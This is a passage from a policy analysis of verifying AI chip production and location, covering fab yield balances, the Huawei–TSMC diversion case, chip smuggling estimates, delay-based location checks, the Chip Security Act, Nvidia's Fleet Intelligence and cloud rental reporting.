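The second term allows for the incomplete dies around the edge. With a radius of 150 mm and an area of 800 mm², the formula gives 88.4 − 23.6, or about 65. The cutting lines between dies bring the number closer to 60.

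Suppose a factory processes 100,000 such wafers in a year. They hold 6 million dies, and if 70% work, the factory should deliver 4.2 million. These figures are invented because manufacturers don't publish their yields.

If inspectors know the yield only to within two percentage points, the factory can report 68%, deliver 4.08 million dies and divert the other 120,000 without its records showing a discrepancy. That is more than the largest number in Baker's definition of a serious violation. The uncertainty is 1.2 dies per wafer whatever the true yield is, so the total grows with the number of wafers the factory processes.

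Counting memory stacks can narrow the gap. If every package has one die and six memory stacks, packaging 4.2 million dies takes 25.2 million stacks. A factory that reports packaging only 4.08 million dies can account for 24.48 million stacks and has to explain what happened to the other 720,000.

Some stacks are lost to packaging failures, but these losses are much smaller than those on the wafer. If inspectors know the share lost to within 0.2 percentage points, the two balances compare as follows.

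| | Wafer balance | Memory balance |
|---|---|---|
| Starting count | 6 million dies | 25.2 million stacks |
| Doubt | 2 points of yield | 0.2 points of packaging loss |
| Items unexplained | 120,000 dies | 50,400 stacks |
| Equivalent in finished chips | 120,000 | 8,400 |

The improvement depends on the packaging figure. With a doubt of one full point, 42,000 chips would remain unexplained.

Inspectors learn from the memory balance how many packages exist, so they could estimate the factory's yield if they also knew the wafer count. To keep its yield secret, the factory would have to withhold that count. It could still let an information barrier use the count to check the wafer balance and display only a pass or a fail. Both sides would have to trust the barrier, which has been hard to achieve in warhead verification.

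Inspectors also need to know which products the factory is making. Nvidia's H200 has six memory stacks around one die, while its B200 has eight stacks around two. A factory could claim to have built 3 million packages with eight stacks each when it had built 4 million with six, since both take 24 million stacks. X-raying a few of the declared packages would expose this, because each would be two stacks short. A factory that filled its undeclared packages with memory from an old stockpile or an unmonitored supplier would be harder to catch.

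### What a sensor should see

Baker describes three ways to produce undeclared chips. A factory could run its declared machines more than it reports, it could hide extra machines on the premises, or the state could build a secret factory. Sensors on the declared machines or their power supply would help detect extra use. Inspectors could look for hidden machines and compare the building with its plans. Purchases of materials and machines might reveal any of the three. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) adds that inspectors could take sample chips midway through production to check that they contain any circuits an agreement requires.

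None of these proposals gives a full specification for the instruments. The secrets listed above suggest roughly where the boundary would lie.

| Place | Record | Leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer entrance | Number of sealed carriers, each with up to 25 wafers | Customers' names, prices |
| Lithography machine | Number of wafers printed with a declared design | Light dose, focus and other settings |
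| Packaging line | Number of packages, with dies and stacks in each | Wiring, materials, causes of failure |
| Final test | Serial numbers of chips that pass | Test results, number of failures |
| Exits | Whether sealed boxes match the declared shipment | Delivery terms |

A factory can comply with every line of this table and still reveal its yield, because measurements from the wafer entrance and the packaging line can be combined to calculate it. The limits must therefore apply to the instruments as a set as well as individually. Wafers spend about three months in production, so a factory that processes 100,000 a year has about 25,000 inside at any time, and any balance of inputs against outputs must include them.

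Rejected dies need as much attention as good ones, because a die that fails for one customer may still be useful to another. Nvidia's H100 die, for example, has 144 processing blocks, and the main version uses only 132, so a few faulty blocks don't make it worthless. Inspectors could require the factory to crush its rejects under observation. Every die would then end up either in a recorded package or in the crusher, and a factory would gain nothing by labelling a good die as a reject. But counting the rejects reveals the yield, so this count would also have to go through the information barrier.

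Watching the exits has a precedent in a 1987 missile treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories. A box of dies is much easier to smuggle past a guard than a missile, so exit checks can support the balance but can't replace it.

### The right count for the wrong customer

In 2020 the United States began restricting chip supplies to Huawei. Late in 2024 it emerged that Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor, contained dies made by TSMC. According to Tweakers' *Reuters: TSMC krijgt mogelijk miljard dollar boete*, a Dutch summary of a Reuters report, the dies had come through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo at once, and the US government later blacklisted the company and considered fining TSMC $1 billion or more. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. CSIS's *The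 Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies.

A wafer balance would not have caught this, because it tracks material and not the identity of the real customer. At 60 dies per wafer and a yield of 70%, 2 million dies take about 48,000 wafers, and every one of them could have appeared in TSMC's books. No material was missing, and TSMC shipped the dies to the company that ordered them, but that company was not the real customer.

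TSMC also had limited means of checking what it was making. BIS says that contracts can prohibit a foundry from analysing a customer's design file, and that a chip's performance can be hard to work out even with the file. The agency therefore turned to two facts that are easier to verify, the manufacturing process and the number of transistors. The foundry always knows the process, and it can estimate the number of transistors without opening the design. If a process fits about 100 million transistors into a square millimetre, a die of 800 mm² has about 80 billion.

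Under the January 2025 rule, a foundry had to presume that a logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre or more advanced process was a restricted AI chip. The foundry could overcome this presumption if BIS had approved the designer, if the designer met certain conditions, or if an approved packaging company vouched for the finished chip. This protects the design fairly well, since nobody outside has to read it. Implementation was slow. In April 2026, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave designers until the end of the year to apply for approval. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reported that a member of Congress was still calling for enforcement that August.

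A stricter rule took effect on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) advises foundries to check where each designer is located and where its ultimate parent company is headquartered. If either location is in China or another listed country, the designer generally needs approval or authorisation from BIS before the foundry can overcome the presumption. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that foundries also need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips to any destination for a designer without approval or authorisation. Designers based in Israel, for instance, can't be authorised and have to seek approval instead.

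These checks address the weakness in the Huawei case more directly than a better count would. A front company could still conceal its owner, but it would have to get through an application to BIS as well as a sales contract. The checks also burden many innocent customers. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC put several shipments on hold while it reviewed its customers. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) adds that TSMC had not confirmed this, and that the rule also covers processors for phones and cars, which use the same manufacturing processes.

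Comparing die purchases with memory purchases might have revealed the problem earlier, because a designer that buys 2 million large dies and no high-bandwidth memory should be asked what the dies are for. Instead, the evidence came from analysts who took apart a finished Ascend processor and recognised TSMC's work. The US government has since moved part of the burden to the buyer. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) describes guidance that presumes a violation behind every Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, so anyone who uses or finances one risks a penalty.

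### Factories that outsiders can't enter

SMIC and other Chinese manufacturers also make AI chips, and no foreign inspector counts them. Outsiders have to estimate production from machine sales, satellite pictures, company accounts and dismantled products, and the errors in these estimates multiply. Suppose analysts think that Chinese factories use between 5,000 and 10,000 wafers a month for AI chips, with 60 dies per wafer and a yield between 30% and 60%. Annual output could then be anywhere from about 1.1 million to 4.3 million chips, a far wider range than would result from a two-point uncertainty about yield at a factory open to inspectors.

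Foreign machine sales are still useful evidence, because China can't buy EUV machines. An article reposted by SoylentNews in January 2026 said that China was reportedly working on its own EUV machine, which had yet to produce a chip. It also said that Beijing had told its chipmakers to use domestic equipment for half of their new capacity. Each domestic machine bought in place of a foreign one will be missing from the foreign sales records that analysts rely on.

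Even under American rules, equipment is hard to track once it is inside China. Between March 2021 and March 2022, the Shanghai affiliate of Exyte, a German engineering company, arranged the transfer of 884 items worth about $2.8 million to SMIC, including flowmeters and pressure transmitters. The items came from suppliers within China, so they did not pass through customs on their way to SMIC. According to Mondaq's *BIS Fines Exyte $1.5 Million For Unlicensed Transfers To China's SMIC* (2026), the company reported the violations itself, which a state-backed programme trying to stay hidden would not do.

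The draft treaty would halt AI chip production at any plant without monitoring. That would close the gap only if China had already agreed to admit inspectors, and China has a reason to refuse. Declaring SMIC's wafers, yields and machines would show the United States how well its export controls were working and which missing machine or material was holding back production. The United States could use that information to tighten the controls.

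## Keeping track of where chips are

A factory count shows how many chips exist, but not where they go after the sale. On 1 October 2026, the United States arrested a man it accuses of sending servers with more than $300 million worth of GPUs to China using documents that gave Malaysia and Singapore as the destinations, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). If the accusation is true, even a perfect factory count would have made no difference, because the false declaration came later, in the shipping papers.

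Anyone who wants to follow a chip after it leaves the factory has to keep three questions apart.

| Question | Usual evidence | What the evidence can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: which chip is this? | Serial number, secret key inside the chip | Where the chip is |
| Location: where is it? | Inspection, cameras, timed replies over the network | Who controls it |
| Custody: whose is it? | Sales records, notices of transfer, company registers | Whether the papers are true |

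Suppose a registered chip is running in a declared building in Johor, Malaysia, and a Chinese company secretly owns the firm that operates it, or rents the chip over the internet. Checks of the chip's identity and location will not detect either arrangement.

### A register, and a key inside the chip

Most tracking schemes start with a register. An entry might hold a chip's serial number, its buyer, and the place or country where the buyer installed it, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group. IAPS cites mobile phones as a working example. Every phone transmits a unique number when it joins a network, and the network blocks the phone if a central register lists it as stolen.

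Chips are harder to police this way. A stolen phone is of little use without a network, so the thief eventually has to expose it to the register, but an AI chip can train models for years in a building with no outside connection.

A register also goes out of date at the first resale unless somebody reports the change. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) proposed that BIS require notice of every export, re-export and transfer of ownership of a controlled AI chip. In the largest American chip-smuggling indictment, prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro steered $2.5 billion of servers to a company that had no room to store or use so many, and that brokers then moved most of them to China (Epoch AI, *Diversion and resale*, 2026). A register updated by such notices would have listed that company with far more servers than it could house, though an official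 would still have had to spot the discrepancy.

The register is sensitive because it reveals every company's computing capacity. To protect this information, the verifier could hold only a commitment to each entry, the kind of salted hash described earlier. The owner would reveal the entries for a site when an inspector came to check it, and the verifier could still detect any later change to the rest.

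A serial number on a label can't prove much from a distance, so many recent chips contain a private key that lets them sign statements about their identity or the software they run. Engineers call this attestation. Someone who extracted the key could falsify the chip's location, which Scher and Thiergart consider the main security issue for remote checks.

Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, suggest identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a stored key. Their prototype re-identified up to 100% of the GPUs in small tests. This would be much harder with a register of millions of chips, because two of them would be more likely to have similar fingerprints.

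### What an inspector counts in a data centre

The simplest way to find out where chips are is to count them on site. Nvidia did this at the sites of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, and Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The difference of about 50,000 is the equivalent of "material unaccounted for" in nuclear safeguards, and it ought to be zero because chips can be counted individually.

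The gap doesn't establish that anyone smuggled the chips. Some could have been in warehouses or in transit on the day of the count, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of them reached China. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States and says it complies with export law, according to the news site Infobae. An inspector with a register of serial numbers could ask for each missing chip, which is more useful than knowing that two totals disagree.

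Inspectors can check a site's chip count by opening a random sample of its servers. A site with 100,000 GPUs, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. Inspectors can count the servers from the aisle, but they have to open some because an empty casing looks the same as a full one. If 125 servers are empty, which means 1,000 chips are missing, opening about 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one empty server. If only ten are empty, inspectors have to open about 3,200 for the same chance.

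Neither Scher and Thiergart nor IAPS gives detailed rules for what the inspector may look at. Managed access in enrichment plants suggests roughly this division.

| The inspector needs to see | The operator can keep out of view |
|---|---|
| Racks and the number of servers in them | Customers' names on doors and screens |
| Serial numbers of sampled servers and chips | Programs, stored data and model weights |
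| Storerooms and loading bays | Network cabling and switch settings |
| Doors through which a server could leave | Alarm systems and guards' schedules |

The operator could cover the cabling or route the visit around it, and keep reference photographs on site under a joint seal, as enrichment plants do. Nothing in the right-hand column helps with a count, because the total reveals the site's capacity, and managed access can't hide that from an inspector who has come to measure it.

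In-person visits are expensive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) recommends saving them for high-risk exports, partly because BIS has a relatively small budget and outdated technology. A video tour costs less but is easier to fake.

A visit also shows only where the chips were that day. One broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check that the customer had installed the equipment properly. Epoch AI nevertheless includes 2,400 chips from that broker in its list of alleged diversions.

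### Fix the position once, then keep watch

Scher and Thiergart's plan separates the first count of chips from later monitoring. For chips already in use, the owner declares where they are and inspectors visit to check. For new chips, monitoring starts at the factory. After that, the verifier needs "continuity of knowledge", evidence that each chip has stayed where it was.

The low-tech way to track chips is with security cameras, which governments could start using at once if they let inspectors in. The cameras mainly need to cover the exits, since the aim is to ensure that declared chips don't leave, and a view of the doors reveals less than a view of the racks. If a camera fails for a week, inspectors have to count the chips again.

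In the high-tech version, the chip periodically reports its location and signs each report to prove its identity. This spares the operator a visit and may reveal only the chip's general location. It requires either newly made chips or a second processor fitted beside each old one, and Scher and Thiergart expect that chips would first need better protection against tampering.

Both versions depend on a complete starting list. A chip smuggled into China in 2024 will not be on the list unless its current owner declares it, and a later promise to keep declared chips in place does not cover undeclared ones.

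### Timing a reply from Malaysia

The most widely discussed way for a chip to report its location remotely is delay-based, meaning the verifier measures how long the chip takes to answer.

1. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key in the register.
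4. It converts the time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.
5. It repeats the exchange and keeps the shortest time, because network congestion can only lengthen a reply.

Nobody can prepare the signature in advance, since the number is new each time. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond (ms), and the message has to go there and back, so

greatest distance = 200 km × round trip in ms ÷ 2.

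A round trip of 10 ms means the chip is at most 1,000 km away. It is probably much closer, because cables don't run straight and routers add delays. The round trip also includes the time the chip takes to sign. If signing took 50 ms, the possible distance would grow by 5,000 km and the check would be nearly useless, so the chip has to sign quickly or the verifier has to know exactly how long signing takes.

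Suppose a company has declared that a chip is at a data centre in Johor Bahru, in southern Malaysia, but officials suspect it is in Guangzhou, in southern China. The landmark is in Kuala Lumpur.

| Possible position | Distance from Kuala Lumpur | Shortest possible round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Johor Bahru | About 300 km | 3 ms |
| Hainan island, China | About 1,900 km | 19 ms |
| Guangzhou, China | About 2,550 km | 26 ms |

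If the signed reply arrives within 10 ms, the chip can't be in Guangzhou or even on Hainan. This holds even if the signal travels at 300 km per millisecond, the speed of light in a vacuum, because the chip could then be at most 1,500 km away, and Hainan is farther than that.

If a reply takes 30 ms, the chip could be anywhere up to 3,000 km away. That range includes Guangzhou, but also Johor Bahru, where the chip may just have a bad connection. A slow reply therefore can't prove that the chip is in China.

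A delayed reply does raise suspicion, because the owner can't make a signal travel faster. A chip in Guangzhou can't match the 10 ms replies that chips in Johor Bahru send every day. A commentary in the Washington Examiner supports the bill on the same grounds, arguing that added delay enlarges the area where the chip might be and that a large area should prompt questions. Landmarks near the declared site are more useful than one in Hong Kong. A very fast reply to a Hong Kong landmark would show that the chip was nearby, but an owner with something to hide would delay that reply too.

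How well this works depends on geography. Kota Kinabalu is also in Malaysia but is about 1,600 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip legitimately located there would take at least 16 ms to reply to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur and would need a closer one. Hanoi is only about 130 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would have to receive a reply within about 1.3 ms to rule out China, and ordinary network delays can take that long. IAPS estimates that the precision of delay-based methods ranges from 10 km to 1,000 km.

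GPS is far more precise, to about 3 metres, but its signals may not reach the inside of a data centre, and the verifier has to accept the position the chip reports.

The method would be less useful to two rival states verifying an agreement than it is to a government tracking chips its companies export. The United States mostly wants to know that an exported chip is not in China, and one fast reply can establish that. An agreement between the two countries would require checking that a chip is still in its declared building, but locating it within a circle 100 km wide around Beijing would not show which building it is in. The two countries would have to rely more on cameras and visits.

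Developers have already demonstrated the signed exchange on Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. IAPS thinks that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. According to *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, BIS named delay-based checks in an earlier authorisation scheme for foreign data centres as a way for applicants to show that their chips hadn't moved. Google already tracks its own AI chips for security purposes, two people familiar with its operations said in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Google has no reason to cheat, though, because it wants to know where its own chips are.

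Further in the future, quantum position verification could confirm a device's location without requiring the verifier to trust the prover's equipment. Help Net Security's *Quantum position verification could lock remote hackers out, NIST shows* (2026) describes an experiment by physicists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and their colleagues. They placed two stations 195 metres apart and sent one of a pair of entangled photons to a device between them. Random instructions from both stations reached the device at the same moment and determined how it measured the photon. A device elsewhere would have answered too late, and copying the photon to share it with an accomplice would have disturbed it in a way the stations could detect. One of the physicists estimated that practical use was more than a decade away. Even then, the method would show that a device at that location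 had answered but would not identify the chip.

### What a reply reveals, and what silence hides

A single timed reply shows that a particular chip was running at a particular moment within a certain distance of the landmark, and it contains nothing about the chip's calculations. IAPS stresses that the owner uses the reply to make a claim and that the verifier can't use it to inspect the machine's contents.

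Thousands of replies together reveal how many working chips a company has in a region and when it switches them off. A change in a chip's usual delay may mean that somebody has moved the chip, although a new cable route can also change the delay. To protect the owner, the landmarks could send the verifier only a yes or no for whether each chip meets a condition, such as being outside China. The verifier would then have to trust whoever runs the landmarks.

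A chip that is switched off, disconnected or still in its box does not reply to a delay-based check, and the verifier cannot tell from the lack of a reply whether a chip has been smuggled or is broken. Avellar notes that these checks reveal little about chips during shipping and storage, when smugglers tend to redirect them.

It makes sense to combine replies with visits, because the replies narrow down which chips an inspector needs to see. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, of which 2,000 are normally off for repairs, and somebody steals 500 of the others. An inspector choosing at random from the whole register would have to ask to see about 600 chips for a 95% chance of picking a stolen one. If the other 97,500 chips have already answered from the right place, the inspector can choose from the 2,500 silent ones and needs to pick only 14 for the same chance.

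The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University reached a similar conclusion in September 2026. Its report *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, found that delay-based checks and physical inspections were the best of the options it assessed (introduced in Tavenner, 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*). A companion cost-benefit analysis, summarised on CSET's *export controls* page, rated the delay-based checks as more cost-effective and recommended adding a small number of inspections.

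### How many chips have gone missing

Estimates of smuggling are large and very uncertain. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, so a more powerful chip counts as more than one. The middle estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

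Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways. First, it added up alleged cases on the export side from indictments and journalism, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that figure to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. This gave a middle estimate of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the likely sales of each, which gave a middle estimate of 700,000.

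The result depends mostly on the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the alleged total, or 141,000, arrived.

| Share detected | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 80% | 176,000 |
| 25% | 564,000 |
| 10% | 1.4 million |

Epoch AI uses 25% as its middle value for the detection rate, with a range from 10% to 80%. It based the 25% partly on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud, since nobody has measured the detection rate for chips. Other estimates of chip smuggling are similar, but they don't provide much independent support. CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. An analyst at ChinaTalk used that figure to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents over two years, and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method to count dealers.

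Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October 2026, according to Infobae, that the diversion found so far was insignificant compared with the capacity China already had. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's list unless most of the allegations are false, because the alleged cases alone equal about a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or made itself. Courts have not yet ruled on many of these cases.

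Public records cover only part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation in Washington that investigates illicit networks, found 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in around six months, as part of larger contracts. Location checks that time a chip's reply could expose a cluster of thousands of smuggled chips more easily than a handful in a university laboratory with an unreliable connection.

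### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House of Representatives six days later, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The bill would require chipmakers to track their advanced processors and alert the government to any that seemed to have reached a banned user, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026.

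According to Infobae, the text accepts three kinds of check: facility inspections, sworn statements by companies, or signals from the processor when it connects. These differ greatly in strength. A sworn statement is only a company's word, and smugglers have already produced false paperwork.

The month the committee voted, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the House bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it. The H100 demonstration weakens the claim that nobody can build such a system, but the association's concern about testing is fair, because a demonstration with cooperative owners doesn't show how the checks would perform across hundreds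 of thousands of chips whose owners include professional smugglers.

Some supporters accept part of this. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software checks are easier to defeat than tamper-proof hardware, but notes that such hardware would probably take much more research. It argues that even an imperfect check would deter the biggest smuggling operations, because a smuggler supplying a large data centre would have to falsify the location of many thousands of chips. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, likewise presents location checks as a practical way to find out where the chips go, which the government currently has no idea about.

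China objects for a different reason. Its cybersecurity agency asked Nvidia whether the company's products contained back doors, hidden means of access that the United States could use, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Nvidia denied that they did. Under the bill, the government could learn where a diverted chip was but could not turn it off. The bill's text rules out any reading that would require a kill switch or a mechanism that limits where a chip can run, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*.

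The worry about what comes next is reasonable, though. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year under which every advanced processor would need a licence to operate and would have to check it before connecting. IAPS also discusses chips that stop working or slow down when they can't verify their location. Buyers in Beijing or Riyadh may suspect that Washington could one day control a chip built to report to it.

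By early December 2026, the Chip Security Act's best chance of passing was as part of the annual defence bill. The Senate's version already included it and two other measures on chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, said he would work to keep them in the final text. The White House had engaged with Congress on the measures but had not endorsed them. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of them would pass.

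### Fleet Intelligence, from optional to required

Nvidia announced its monitoring software in December 2025, before Congress acted. It called the service opt-in and said its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or back doors. Under the policy of 30 November 2026, GPU-rental companies ("neoclouds") outside the United States must run the software, now called Fleet Intelligence.

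The customer installs a small program on each server that collects data and sends it to Nvidia but can't change the server's settings. Its source code is public, so customers can check what it collects. For the identity check, the GPU measures its own low-level software and signs the result. An Nvidia service then compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand.

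The software collects much more than a location check needs. Nvidia lists power use, temperature, workload, memory traffic, network health and errors. It says the program gathers only data about the machines, but workload figures show how busy a neocloud is, and therefore how well its business is doing. Most customers installed the software to get these figures about their own machines. Under the new policy, a company may have to share them with its main supplier even if it would rather not.

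The signed identity check works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The service can monitor the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but doesn't offer the check for it, even though the independent demonstration used an H100. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but in its technical description it explains how the service establishes a GPU's identity and not how it establishes location. Without knowing the method, outsiders can't judge how well a determined owner could disguise a chip's location.

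The requirement also applies to companies that present themselves as cloud providers. A front company that buys servers and immediately ships them elsewhere is unlikely to install anything, so Nvidia still depends on checking its buyers and visiting sites after delivery.

Honest buyers may welcome a way to prove where their chips are if it helps them get export licences. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that new Commerce Department rules require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced a new layer of compliance, and he worried about "vilifying an entire region". He said his company would gladly promise to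 install Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool if that helped its customers get approval.

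## What cloud providers can report about their customers

A company barred from buying an advanced chip can still rent its computing power over the internet, and checks on the chip's location will not reveal this. Anyone who wants to know about such rentals has to ask the cloud provider. Many companies have rented chips this way. As the United States tightened controls on chip exports to China in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Companies based in China could not lawfully buy the best chips but appeared free to rent time on them, and data centres in neighbouring countries met the demand.

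### Who the customer is, and what the chips are for

An end-user check identifies who ultimately benefits from the computing power, and an end-use check identifies what they do with it. A customer can pass one and fail the other. A Chinese retailer that rents chips to recommend shoes fails on ownership under the American rules, although they allow that use. A Norwegian company that trains a model for a Chinese one has an acceptable owner, and the problem appears only when someone checks whom the model is for.

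Providers already collect some evidence on both questions in order to run their business and send bills.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, company documents | Who signed the contract | Who owns or controls that company |
| Payment details | Who pays | Whether the payer acts for someone else |
| Number and type of chips, hours rented | The most computing the customer can have done | What the chips calculated |
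| Electricity use | Whether the chips were busy | Which job kept them busy |
| Volume of network traffic | How much data moved, and when | What the data contained |

Cloud providers normally can't see their customers' code, training data or model weights. Contracts and privacy laws often forbid providers from looking, and customers can encrypt their files. Customers that rent whole machines may also control nearly all the software on them. Providers see more when they run the training software themselves as a service, but the largest AI developers rarely buy that service.

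### From an invoice to a number of calculations

Billing records put a ceiling on the size of any model a customer can have trained:

total operations = chips × hours × 3,600 × operations per second × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a job achieves. It is often between 30% and 50% in large training runs, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

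The result needs a threshold for comparison, such as 10^26 operations. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the United States issued in January 2025, controlled the weights of certain models trained with at least that many operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The US government never enforced the rule and has since withdrawn it.

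Suppose a customer rents 20,000 Nvidia H100s for 90 days, or 2,160 hours. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many on less precise 8-bit numbers.

| Arithmetic | Utilisation | Total operations | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 100% | 1.6 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 16-bit | 40% | 6.2 × 10^25 | No |
| 8-bit | 100% | 3.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 8-bit | 40% | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |

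The invoice shows the exact number of chips and hours but not the utilisation or the type of arithmetic, so the provider can't tell from its bills whether this customer crossed the threshold. The customer may have used the chips for all three months to answer users' questions, without training anything.

Billing records are much more useful for ruling out large runs by small customers. A customer renting 5,000 H100s for 90 days could perform only 7.8 × 10^25 operations, even with perfect utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, so the provider can rule out a run of 10^26 operations on its own machines without knowing anything about the customer's code.

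But the customer could rent 5,000 chips from each of four providers. Each provider would correctly report that the customer had stayed below the threshold on its machines, although the four ceilings add up to 3.1 × 10^26. Training one model at four sites at once is difficult because the chips have to exchange results constantly, and the links between companies are much slower than the network inside a data centre. It would be easier to use the providers in turn, renting 20,000 chips from the first for about three weeks, then copying the partly trained weights to the second and continuing training there.

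A verifier who receives all four reports can add them up if they name the same customer. If the customer has set up four companies, the verifier also has to find out who owns them. Splitting the work between accounts at a single provider creates the same problem, though the provider may notice that the accounts share a bank or an administrator.

### Training a model or answering questions

A provider that can't read its customer's code may still be able to guess what kind of job is running. When thousands of chips train a model together, they repeatedly pause their calculations to exchange results, so their power use tends to rise and fall in step. The internal network is busy day and night for weeks, while little data enters or leaves the building. A service that answers questions exchanges many small messages with the outside world, and its load is usually highest when its users are awake.

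Under favourable conditions, power readings can help identify the program a computer is running. In 2020 the computer security researchers Bogdan Copos and Sean Peisert used them to recognise programs on a rack of scientific computers, and reported finding the right program up to 95% of the time. The programs were known scientific ones, and nobody was trying to disguise them. A cloud provider, however, has to classify new programs from customers who may have a reason to mislead it.

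Even with 95% accuracy, most alarms could be false, because large training runs are rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, of which ten are training runs that it should report. If its classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it will raise about 59 alarms, of which only nine or ten will be correct.

Accuracy is likely to fall further in several situations:

- The developer trains by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and learns from their scores. Much of that work looks like inference because it is inference.
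- The operator smooths out power swings to protect the electricity grid, which removes part of the pattern.
- The job is small, or shares its machines with other jobs.
- The customer adds useless calculations or mixes two kinds of work on purpose.

If disguising a training run takes up 20% of the chips' time, the customer needs 25% more chip-hours to finish the same training. A state-backed programme might willingly pay for them. An alarm from a classifier is a reason to question the customer, but proving exactly what was computed would need detailed records from the machines.

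### How renting came under export control

For years, US export rules did not cover computing capacity provided through the cloud. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reached this conclusion in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The provider sent the customer no hardware, software or technology, so it was not exporting anything.

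In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a different approach, modelled on banking rules. American cloud providers would have to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the proposal by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting duty.

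In May 2025, BIS warned that supplying advanced chips to cloud providers that train models for companies based in China was a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes. Its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, set out in the Federal Register, required the buyer to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. That condition relies on the honesty of the buyer, whose own compliance is in question.

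The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 regulates the rental of computing power by controlling the supply of chips. According to the official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo access to a "significant volume of computing power". A company counts as being from one of these countries if its headquarters or ultimate parent is there.

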